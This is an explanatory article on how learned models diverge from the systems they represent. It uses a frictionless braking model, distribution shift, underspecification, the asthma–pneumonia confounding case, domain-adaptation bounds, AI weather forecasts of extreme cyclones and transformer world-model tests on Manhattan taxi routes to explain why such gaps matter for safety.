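# How learned models diverge from the systems they represent, and why this is a safety concern

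## What is the gap between a learned model and the system it represents?

A learned model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to recorded data. Engineers use learned models to forecast the weather, read medical scans and, increasingly, control machines such as cars and robots. The data come from a real system, such as the atmosphere or a stretch of road, which the model represents incompletely. *Model mismatch* is any difference between what a learned model implies about a system and what the system does. Some mismatch is normal, and most is harmless. It becomes a safety problem when a person or machine relies on the model in a situation where the difference is large.

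### How a model comes out of data

The *data-generating process* is the real mechanism that produces the observations a model learns from. It includes both the system and the way people sample and measure it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) separates the world from the observation function that turns it into data. For a program that reads handwritten digits, the world is people drawing numerals with pen and paper, and the observation function covers the cameras and the digitisation. Nobody can write down either one in full. The program receives only the resulting 784 brightness values per image.

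To train a model, the developer chooses a loss function, which measures how far a prediction lies from the recorded answer, and the computer adjusts the model's parameters until the average loss over the training examples, called the training error, is small. The developer's real aim is a low generalisation error, which is the expected loss over everything the data-generating process might produce. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that nobody can compute this number exactly because the true distribution is unknown. Developers instead estimate it using test examples, which they hold back from training. The estimate is only good if the training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution.

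In a system that changes over time, the *state* is the system's full situation at one moment, including everything that affects what happens next. An *observation* is what the sensors record of the state. An *action* is something a controller can do, and a *policy* is a rule that maps situations to actions. A *world model* is a learned model that represents the state of an environment and predicts how it changes, often in response to actions. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the main parts of a world model are an encoder, which compresses observations into a *latent state* (the model's internal numerical description of the situation), and a dynamics model, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. In one early design, the encoder reduced images of 64 by 64 pixels to 32 numbers. Repeatedly feeding the dynamics model its own outputs produces a multi-step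 prediction, or *rollout*.

A system runs in a *closed loop* when its outputs affect its later inputs. A thermostat, for example, switches on the heating, which warms the room and changes the next temperature reading. In a closed loop, an error in the model changes what the system does, and so changes the data it receives next.

### A braking model without friction

Every model is an *abstraction*, a simplified description that keeps some variables and relations of a system and drops the rest. Li and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose internal model is a floor plan marked with the robot's position. The floor plan leaves out the living room's curtains, smell and temperature. Such omissions are easier to forget with a model that fits images, language and molecular measurements all at once than with a floor plan, and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that this power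 makes the model easier to confuse with the world itself.

Suppose a developer wants to predict how far a car travels after its brakes engage and before it stops. The developer records many stops on dry roads, with speed as the only input and distance as the output.

The physics is simple. As Nave, in *Stopping Distance for Auto*, explains, friction between tyres and road must do enough work to use up the car's kinetic energy. For a car of mass m at speed v, with friction coefficient μ and gravitational acceleration g, that means μmgd = ½mv². The mass cancels, and the distance is

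d = v²/(2μg).

Nave gives 0.8 as a nominal value of the friction coefficient μ for good tyres on a good road, but friction may be dramatically lower on wet, icy or oily surfaces. Trafitec's *Braking distance friction and driver behaviour* (2024) lists g = 9.81 m/s² for the Danish road standards. With that value, a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs about 25.5 m to brake to a stop when μ is 0.8, and 68 m on a slippery surface where μ is 0.3.

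The dry-road data lead to the model d = v²/15.7, which is exactly right for dry roads. The constant 15.7 includes friction as a fixed value, but nothing in the data would reveal this.

If all real trips are at 20 m/s and 1% of them take place on the slippery surface, the model is correct on 99 trips out of 100 and 42.5 m short on the other, so its mean error is only about 0.43 m. Adding the slippery trips to the training data hardly helps, because a model that receives only the speed must give the same answer for every trip at 20 m/s. The best single answer is the median, still 25.5 m, if the loss is absolute error, or the mean, 25.9 m, if it is squared error. Both are still more than 42 m short on the slippery surface.

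### When a model is faithful

There is an exact way to ask whether a model has kept enough. Let s be the true state, a an action and f the real dynamics, so that f(s,a) is the state that really follows. Let h be the encoder, which turns the state, by way of whatever the sensors pick up, into a latent state. Let f̂ be the learned dynamics. The model is *faithful* when

h(f(s,a)) = f̂(h(s),a).

We can get an encoding of the system's next state by letting the system take a step and encoding the result, or by encoding the current state and having the model predict the next encoding. If the two results always match, the model can replace the system for one step and, by repetition, for a rollout of any length.

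Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) base their definition on this condition in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, and *world2vec* (2026) states the same requirement for physical systems in continuous time. An exact match is hard to achieve for anything learned from data. In *When does a control system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026) let the two results differ by up to an error ε that depends on the problem, but require the match to hold over enough starting states to justify confidence.

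An encoder that outputs zero for every state satisfies the equation trivially, since zero always follows zero. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore add a strict second condition, that two different states never share a latent state. The world models they tested were not faithful when learning from camera images, even in very simple simulated environments.

A model used for a single task does not need to match the system in every detail. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a robot that washes dishes. New wallpaper in the kitchen changes what the robot observes but not its job, so the model only needs to describe where the dishes are and how dirty they are. Formally, a model may merge two situations if they bring equal reward (the numerical score for the task) and equal chances of moving into each merged group of states,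 a rule that *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) sets out for pairs of states and actions. *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020) notes that a policy that is optimal in the simplified model translates back into an optimal policy for the original.

The braking model, whose encoder keeps only speed, passes this kind of test for mass but fails it for friction. A light car and a heavy car that brake from 20 m/s on a dry road both slow to about 12.2 m/s after one second, so the model does not need mass to predict speed. On the slippery surface, a car braking from 20 m/s is still moving at 17.1 m/s after one second. The dry-road and slippery-road cars start in the same latent state and take the same action, so a deterministic model must predict the same speed for both and be wrong about at least one. A model that outputs probabilities could at best divide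 its forecast between the two speeds. Whether an omission is harmless also depends on what the model is meant to predict. A model of crash damage would need mass, because a heavier car carries more energy at the same speed.

### Three sources of mismatch

Mismatch can enter through the data, through the representation, or through change in the system itself.

A dataset can be an unrepresentative sample of a system. Suppose the drivers who record the braking data stay at home when it snows. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the effect of such gaps. A model trained on the recorded cases learns the true distribution of the outcome y given the input x, multiplied by a factor. This factor is the probability that a case with that x and y enters the dataset, divided by the probability that any case with that x does.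 If recording doesn't depend on the outcome, the factor is 1 and the learned distribution is correct. In the braking example, a 68 m stop has no chance of entering the dataset, so the factor is 0 and the model treats such a stop as impossible. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease that affects older men. It took its sick samples from patients and its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease.

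A representation can omit something relevant. Gruber and colleagues define the resulting bias as the difference between the expected outcome given everything that matters and the expected outcome given only the recorded inputs. At 20 m/s, the expected stopping distance given only the recorded inputs is 25.9 m, so the bias is about −0.4 m on dry roads and +42 m on slippery ones. In the dataset, this looks like random noise with a standard deviation of about 4.2 m, although neither kind of stop is random. An error band based on that spread is too wide for dry roads and far too narrow for slippery ones. A larger neural network would not help. Gruber and colleagues reject the common view that a sufficiently flexible model makes this kind of uncertainty negligible, because that view assumes the data contain every relevant feature, measured without error.

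A system can also change after the model is trained. Tyres wear down and camera lenses degrade. Sometimes the model causes the change, in a closed loop where its outputs affect its later inputs. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender starts using shoes to decide who gets a loan, all the applicants wear Oxfords, but they are no more creditworthy than before.

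These sources interact. The missing friction variable does no harm while the roads stay dry, so the omission can go unnoticed for years until the weather changes.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the probability distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on. An input is *out-of-distribution* when it has little or no probability under the training distribution. Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the relation between inputs x and outcomes y has changed.

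In **covariate shift**, the inputs change but the relation P(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. For braking, suppose all the training trips ran at city speeds between 10 and 15 m/s, and the model is a straight line through the true dry braking distances at those two speeds. The line is accurate to within 0.4 m in that range. At 30 m/s, with the same road and tyres, it predicts 38 m, but the car needs 57 m.

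In **label shift**, the outcomes become more or less common, while P(x|y), the distribution of inputs for each outcome, stays the same. It fits cases where the outcome causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. For example, a second model might classify the road surface from a camera image that is ten times as likely on a slippery road as on a dry one. If 1% of roads are slippery, the chance that this one is slippery is about 9%. In a winter when 20% are slippery, the chance rises to 71%, but a classifier that learned the old frequency will still report 9%.

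In **concept shift**, the relation P(y|x) between input and output changes. After a night of frost, a car braking from 20 m/s takes 68 m to stop instead of 25.5 m.

The laws of friction were the same during the frost, however, and the relation between speed and distance changed only because friction was not among the inputs. If the model also received a friction measurement, the same frost would be a covariate shift, with more inputs at low μ. The type of shift therefore depends partly on what the developer chose to record. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) explains that when a hidden variable affects both inputs and outcomes, a change in it can produce all of these shifts at once. Drivers slow down on ice, for example, so speeds, distances and the relation between them all change. Pooling the data can even reverse the apparent relation. If drivers do 15 m/s on dry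 roads and 12 m/s on slippery ones, they need 14.3 m and 24.5 m to stop, and a straight line fitted to both groups implies that faster cars stop sooner. The paper reports a reversal of this kind in an experiment with a linear model that received only the visible input.

No method can handle every possible distribution shift. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of the correct label for every cat picture changing to "dog" overnight while the pictures stay the same, so no method could detect the change from the inputs alone. Any bound on a model's error under shift therefore depends on an assumption about how the old and new distributions are related.

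### Why the average is the wrong measure for safety

At 20 m/s, the model predicts that the car will stop 25.5 m after it starts braking, so a system that relies on the model waits until an obstacle is 30 m away to brake. On a dry road the car stops in time, but on the slippery surface it hits the obstacle at about 15 m/s (54 km/h). With a different model that takes friction into account but always overestimates the stopping distance by one metre, the system would have braked much earlier on the slippery road. This second model's mean error is more than twice as large, so ranking by average error would favour the first model even though it is more dangerous.

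*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety as reducing both the risk of harmful events, where the probabilities are known, and the uncertainty that remains where they are not. Minimising average loss addresses only the risk, and does so imperfectly, because a loss function usually measures the distance between two numbers rather than injury or death. The training sample may come from the wrong distribution or leave large regions empty, and in those cases the model's output depends on its built-in assumptions rather than on evidence. Varshney does not think this matters in every application. Optimising the average is sensible for a web portal that picks news stories, since it makes millions of minor mistakes. It is less suitable for medical diagnosis, where a system may serve only a handful of patients and each error can be grave.

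Ordinary testing has the same weakness. A random test set of 100 trips has a 37% chance of containing no slippery trips, in which case the braking model has zero error.

Road engineers take a cruder approach and plan for a bad case. The University of Idaho's guidance on stopping sight distance, the length of road a driver must be able to see to stop, uses friction values for wet pavement because they are lower than those for dry pavement. The Danish standards that Trafitec describes also use measurements from wet but clean roads. This margin covers ordinary rain but not ice.

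## Why can a model fit its data and still fail when conditions change?

The braking model fails on ice because friction is not among its inputs. A model that has every input it needs can also fail in new conditions. Many different models usually fit the same training data, and a good fit does not show which of them is right.

### Many models fit the same data

A training procedure is *underspecified* when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this is a key reason models perform worse than expected in use.

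Their simplest example is a simulated epidemic. In a standard epidemic model, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D is the average number of days that person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts can therefore be used to estimate this difference, but not β or D separately. If the growth rate is 0.1 per day, a disease with β = 0.6 and D = 2 fits the counts as well as one with β = 0.15 and D = 20. But at the peak of the epidemic, about 1.5% of the population is infected with the shorter illness, compared with about 30% for the longer one.

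D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from this same epidemic model, so it had no missing variables or errors in its equations. The forecast still depended on the arbitrary value of D at which the computer began its search. Epidemiologists address this problem by using outside information, such as studies of how the virus develops in patients, to help determine D.

Similarly, when a neural network has more parameters than training examples, many settings of its parameters fit the data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies were almost equally accurate, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily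 pixelated versions of the same photographs, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on pixelated ones.

The differences between the copies matter more here than the overall drop in accuracy, because they show that the copies had learned different rules that happened to agree on ordinary photographs. If pixelated images were just harder, all the copies should have lost about the same amount.

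The researchers repeated the test with 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier first trained on a much bigger image collection. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
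| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Scale and pretraining raised the mean on every test, often by a lot. The spread shrank to a third for pixelated images but more than doubled for altered contrast and for ObjectNet. All 30 copies shared one pretrained starting point, so the figures leave out any variation that a different pretraining run would have added. Both models are small by today's standards, and the result does not show how far the problem persists in much larger ones.

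The same thing happened with a medical model that was meant for real use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. They compared two versions closely and found that their calibration, or how well their predicted probabilities matched the true frequencies, was almost equally good for the four types of camera in the training data but differed markedly for a fifth. A hospital that had tested both versions only on the first four types would have had no reason to prefer either.

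### Shortcut features

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the conditions where people will use the model. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had used the ink to circle lesions they judged cancerous, so it predicted cancer very well in the training data, but it is useless for a patient whom no doctor has examined yet.

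The most accurate possible model of that dataset has to use the ink, because the markings record a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information that is not in the picture. More photographs from the same clinics would only strengthen the association.

A model can fit its data equally well without some other shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. All had similar accuracy, from 96.0% to 96.5%. The researchers then tested them on sentences in which the grammar settles the answer but a stereotype about professions might interfere. For each version, they measured how closely its gender associations followed the real share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, depending on the random seeds. A developer could therefore choose a weakly stereotyped version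 with little loss of accuracy, but would need a test designed to reveal the difference. To remove the ink shortcut, the developer would have to change the data.

### Why asthma appeared to lower the risk of death

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset, they assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method based on a weighted sum. A third method produced rules that people could read, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

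The rule was true of the data because patients with asthma who came in with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital care, their risk of dying would have been much higher than average.

Some invented numbers show why a true pattern was dangerous here. Suppose 11% of all pneumonia patients die, but only 6% of those with asthma, nearly all of whom receive intensive care. Suppose 25% of the asthma patients would die if they stayed at home. A model that predicts 6% for asthma patients is correct, and a test on held-out patients from the same hospitals would confirm it. But the hospital wants to decide whom to send home, and the relevant number for that is 25%. Statisticians write the recorded rate as P(death | asthma) and the rate under home care as P(death | asthma, do(home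 care)), where "do" means that the hospital imposes home care. If no asthma patients stayed at home, the records contain no information about how they would fare there.

A hospital that followed the model would have withdrawn the treatment that made the prediction true. This is an example of *confounding*, in which data mix the effects of two factors that vary together. In the pneumonia records, patients with asthma were more likely to receive intensive care, so the model attributes the benefit of the care to the asthma.

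Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could easily correct it by changing the weight on asthma. They could also have fixed the neural networks, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs. They still decided not to use the networks on patients, because they had no way to find other patterns of the same kind. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive especially intensive treatment, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

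That caution looks justified. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more accurate but still readable model to the records of 14,199 patients from the project. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect this is also because these patients receive care earlier and more aggressively.

### A bound on the error in new conditions

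How much worse can a model get when conditions change? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit for models that answer yes-or-no questions. They call the training conditions the source, S, and the new conditions the target, T. Let H be the set of rules from which the training procedure can choose. Then every rule h in H satisfies

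ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S,T) + λ.

The left side is the target error, the share of wrong answers the rule gives in the new conditions. The source error ε_S(h) is the share of wrong answers it gives in the training conditions, and an ordinary held-out test estimates it.

The HΔH-divergence, d_HΔH, measures how much source and target inputs differ, counting only differences that affect how often rules in H disagree with each other. Any two rules disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these fractions for any pair of rules, so it lies between 0 and 2. A developer needs inputs from both conditions to estimate it, but not the correct answers. In practice, the developer can train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more mistakes the best such classifier makes, the smaller the divergence.

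The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in H achieves. If λ is large, no rule in H works well under both conditions.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. In the new conditions, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two rules disagree. By the definition of the divergence, their disagreement rate in the new conditions exceeds their rate in the training conditions by at most half the divergence. In the training conditions, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they do so at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these terms gives the bound.

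We can illustrate each term by turning the braking example into a yes-or-no question: will the car stop within 30 m? In this version, all the training roads are dry, all the new roads are slippery, and speeds are spread evenly between 10 and 20 m/s on both. On dry roads the answer is always yes, since even at 20 m/s a car needs only 25.5 m to stop. On slippery roads the answer is yes only below about 13.3 m/s.

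A model that always answers yes has zero source error, and the divergence is also zero because the speeds have the same distribution on both kinds of road. Yet the model is wrong on 67% of the slippery trips. At any speed between 13.3 and 20 m/s, the correct answer is yes on a dry road and no on a slippery one, so a rule that receives only the speed must be wrong on one of them. The best combined error, λ, is therefore 67%. This accounts for all of the model's error on the slippery trips, so the bound is met exactly.

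Nobody can estimate λ without labels (correct answers) from the new conditions. Suppose an engineer collects a million speeds from the new roads but no stopping distances. The speeds would look the same if the roads were dry, in which case λ would be zero. To distinguish the two cases, the engineer has to measure some stopping distances on the new roads.

As with the night of frost, the relation between speed and outcome seems to change only because friction is not measured. If the developer adds a friction sensor, one rule can be right on both surfaces, so λ falls to zero. But every training input has high friction and every new input has low friction, so the divergence rises to its maximum of 2, provided H contains rules that can tell the two surfaces apart. The bound then allows an error of 100%. The sensor still helps because the problem now appears in the divergence, which, unlike λ,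 can be estimated without labels, and the friction readings alone are enough to give a warning.

Even in favourable cases the bound is loose. Estimating the divergence from a finite sample adds another term, which Ben-David and colleagues give explicitly. For the simplest kind of rule, a single speed threshold, with 10,000 inputs from each set of conditions and 95% confidence, this term is about 0.19, so the bound would permit an error of 19% even if nothing had changed. Ben-David and colleagues describe their result as relative to λ and are mainly interested in cases where λ is small, such as adapting a spam filter to a new user who broadly agrees with other people about what spam is. A safety engineer usually cannot assume that λ is small.

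### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

Weak and strong storms follow the same physics, so weather forecasting is a good test of whether a model can go beyond its data. An AI weather model might learn from weak storms how pressure, wind and moisture interact, and then forecast a stronger storm than any in its records. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing strong storms from the training data in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record.

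They used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead and produces longer forecasts by rollout. Its training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. In a cyclone, lower pressure at the centre means a stronger storm. From the data for 1979 to 2015, the researchers made five training sets:

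- The full set contained everything.
- The "no strong cyclones" set left out all samples in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa. This removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, and a quarter of the data.
- The control set was equally small, but the researchers removed samples at random and kept every strong cyclone.
- Two regional sets left out strong cyclones only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic.

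The researchers trained five copies of the model on each set, with different random starting values, for a total of 25 models. They then forecast 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5 in ERA5. Each model made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different initial conditions.

Hurricane Lee in 2023 is typical of the results. Its winds increased by 140 km/h within a day. The models trained on the full set and on the control set forecast this intensification fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all of their forecasts reached Category 5. The models trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken at first. In all of their forecasts, the pressure stayed above 980 hPa throughout the five days, equivalent to a moderate Category 3 storm at worst. Nothing in their output indicated that these forecasts were unreliable.

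Across the 20 storms, these models followed the intensification for about a day, until the real storm approached 988 hPa, and then their forecast storms almost stopped strengthening. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than this, the models weakened it, back towards the range of their training data. A general lack of data cannot explain the failure, because the control models had equally little data and did well.

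The problem did not show up in standard scores. The models trained with and without strong cyclones forecast global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of strong cyclones about equally well.

The training data of the models that failed included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. Those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. In the tropics, very low pressure goes with very strong wind, but elsewhere the connection is much looser. Checking each variable separately would have found nothing unusual about a Category 5 cyclone. Sun and colleagues conclude that training on one kind of storm helps a model forecast another only if the two have similar dynamics.

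The regional models, trained without strong cyclones from one ocean, did better. They forecast intensification for every cyclone tested in that ocean, often to well below 970 hPa. The models trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones matched the full models on 3 of the 13 storms there. These results surprised the researchers because the inputs implicitly indicate location, so a model could have tied what it learned to one place.

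The full models forecast Category 5 storms fairly well without reproducing a basic relation between wind and pressure, which complicates the idea that they had learned the physics. In a real cyclone, the pressure force towards the centre approximately balances the Coriolis and centrifugal forces on the rotating wind. ERA5 storms show this balance, but forecasts from both the full models and those trained without strong cyclones violated it within about 200 km of the centre. The missing balance therefore does not explain why the models trained without strong cyclones failed, and enforcing it might not help them.

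The experiment tested one model on one kind of extreme, but Sun and colleagues expect the result to hold for other AI weather models because they learn in much the same way. Two other papers describe similar failures. In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) recount a 2019 experiment with the Lorenz system, three equations that produce chaotic motion. A neural network reproduced the system almost perfectly when its training data covered all of it, but did very poorly in any region left out of the training data. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) compared AI models with a physics-based simulation of a California storm in a future climate. The AI model with FourCastNet's architecture lost almost the entire effect of the changed climate within 24 hours.

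### Later tests on record-breaking weather

Retraining a weather model many times takes a lot of computation, so most later studies take trained models and test them on record-breaking weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) did this for the whole globe in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. Messori and colleagues report that the test data for 2020 alone contained 162,751 heat records over land, counting each grid point and time separately, along with tens of thousands of cold and wind records. Across all weather, three leading AI models were mostly more accurate than the physics-based forecast of the European weather centre ECMWF. On the records, the physics-based forecast was more accurate at nearly all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors were larger the further an event exceeded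 the old record.

Two research groups have since disputed what this proves. The AI models in the comparison each gave a single forecast and had been trained to minimise squared error, which rewards predicting the average of all plausible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be either 38 °C or 42 °C with equal probability, and the record is 41 °C. Even a perfect model trained this way would forecast 40 °C. It would never predict a record, although there is a 50% chance of one, and it would be 2 °C too low whenever one occurred. A fairer test uses models that produce an ensemble, a set of possible outcomes, and measures how much probability they gave to a record.

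*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The figures for two AI ensembles were 9–17% and 11–21%. A routine statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%, so most of its misses came from errors that are easy to fix. The AI ensembles still did better than the corrected ensemble on scores that also penalise false alarms.

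*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's and got similar results for temperature. In two-day forecasts, the AI systems scored 18–34% better than ECMWF's on heat records and 34–41% better on cold records. For wind, three of them were better and one was much worse.

Their breakdown of the scores shows that three of the four AI systems did worse than the physics-based ensemble when the most extreme heat, far beyond the old records, occurred. These three still scored better overall because they raised fewer false alarms, while the ensemble predicted such heat about eight times too often. Such heat occurred in only 28 cases, many of them probably from the same few heatwaves. When extreme cold occurred, all four AI systems did better than the ensemble. When Van Velthoven and colleagues checked the forecasts against ECMWF's operational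 data instead of ERA5, three of the four AI systems generally lost their lead on ordinary heat records, but they mostly still led on more extreme ones.

These studies show that Zhang and colleagues' result does not hold for AI weather models in general. They do not overturn the cyclone experiment, because none of these researchers removed comparable events from the training data. As Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, a local record may resemble weather from another place that is in the training data.

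*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested recent AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. The best, FGN, gave better probabilities for a storm's position than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the storms compared in 2025, but it still underestimated peak winds in forecasts of up to several days. All of these models had strong cyclones in their training data.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) suggests that the failure Sun and colleagues found is not inevitable for every kind of model. The paper describes a model that generates realistic rainstorms. Its developers removed the 96 most extreme storm periods from the training data, including Hurricane Harvey, and the model still produced many storms in the excluded range. However, the developers gave it each storm's initial rainfall and set it to generate extreme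 storms. Producing a plausible storm of a given size is also easier than forecasting that a particular storm will reach that size.

### How far broader training data help

If a model can transfer what it learned from one ocean to another, more varied data may be the remedy, because with enough variety most new situations would resemble something in the training set. There is good evidence for this. In April 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the heaviest rainfall for its region in the training data of current AI weather models. According to Messori and colleagues, two of these models forecast it up to eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues think the models had learned from similar events elsewhere in the world, an effect they call *translocation*. Broader training similarly raised the accuracy of BiT, an image classifier, on altered contrast from 9% to 46%.

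Broader training data reduce what Ben-David and colleagues call the divergence between training conditions and new ones. For weather models, such data may cover most events that are new to one region, but they can't cover an event stronger than anything of its kind on Earth since 1979. A warming climate makes such events more likely.

It is also hard to know in advance which events resemble the training data in the ways that matter. The storms outside the tropics had the right pressures, but they did not help. Messori and colleagues describe a cold front that crossed the American High Plains in December 2022, where the temperature at one point fell 13.8 °C in ten seconds. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and location better than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the AI models did not reproduce the extreme temperature contrast. The researchers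 who studied the event suggest that these models had learned how fast such fronts typically move. If so, their reliance on typical cases would explain both the better timing and the missed temperature contrast.

Collecting data from more conditions does not supply a missing variable. Adding slippery roads to the braking data barely changed the model, because it still received only the speed. Similarly, if every hospital sends pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, records from a thousand more hospitals will strengthen the statistical support for the same misleading rule. To correct it, researchers would need records of asthma patients who received ordinary care or none, but Caruana and colleagues note that changing patients' treatment to collect such data is usually unethical.

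## Do sequence models recover the system behind their data?

Researchers know the rules that produced every data point from a street map or a simulated solar system, so they can compare a model with the system itself instead of with more data. When a model of the atmosphere or a hospital fails, it is hard to tell which part of the system the model got wrong, because nobody can write down the system's complete rules.

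Such comparisons have led to two disputes, one about taxi routes and one about planetary orbits. In both, the model is a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind most language models. It is trained only to predict the next item in a sequence and, unlike the world models used for control, has no separate part that predicts the effects of actions.

### Why legal moves are a weak test

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied deterministic finite automata, which are systems with a finite number of states, a list of legal moves in each state, and a fixed rule for where each move leads. In a taxi route, for example, the state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination, and a move is a direction such as north or south-west.

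The obvious test is whether the model's next move is legal. A model that identifies exactly the legal moves in every state has recovered the system, but one that only scores close to 100% may have learned nothing about it. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random will suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

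A stricter test uses longer continuations. Two routes that end at the same intersection, with the same destination, must allow the same onward routes. Two different states must differ in at least one continuation, though the difference may appear only after many moves. The test gives two scores based on these requirements. *Compression* measures whether the model accepts the same continuations after two routes to the same state, and *distinction* measures whether it correctly separates different states.

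### An incoherent map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues built the taxi data from the pickup and drop-off points of real rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. They connected these points in three ways: by the shortest path, by the shortest path after randomly altering street lengths to imitate traffic, and by a random walk. They trained separate transformers on each kind of route.

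The random-walk model did best. Nearly 100% of its predicted turns were legal, and 99% of the complete routes it generated were valid. A *probe*, a simple function trained to read a fact about the world from a network's internal numbers, also identified the taxi's current intersection 99% of the time.

On the stricter measures, the model separated different states almost perfectly but scored only 0.50 out of 1 for compression. The researchers then drew the street map implied by the model's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route would not otherwise fit. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, which suggested that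 the model's errors were not just occasional slips.

Forced detours made many of the models' routes invalid. When the researchers gave each proposed turn a 75% chance of being replaced by the legal turn the model ranked lowest, only 51% of the random-walk model's routes were valid. The shortest-path model was far more fragile. Replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones cut its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformers were very far from recovering the street map.

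### What researchers found inside the model

A model can produce bad routes because its internal map is wrong or because it loses track of its position on an accurate map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the random-walk model to find out which had happened.

At each layer of this network, the model's internal state is a list of 1,600 numbers, or a point in a 1,600-dimensional space. For each intersection, the researchers averaged the states that occurred when a taxi was there and subtracted the overall average, which gave them one direction in the space per intersection. On new rides, they located the taxi by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current state. This method was correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

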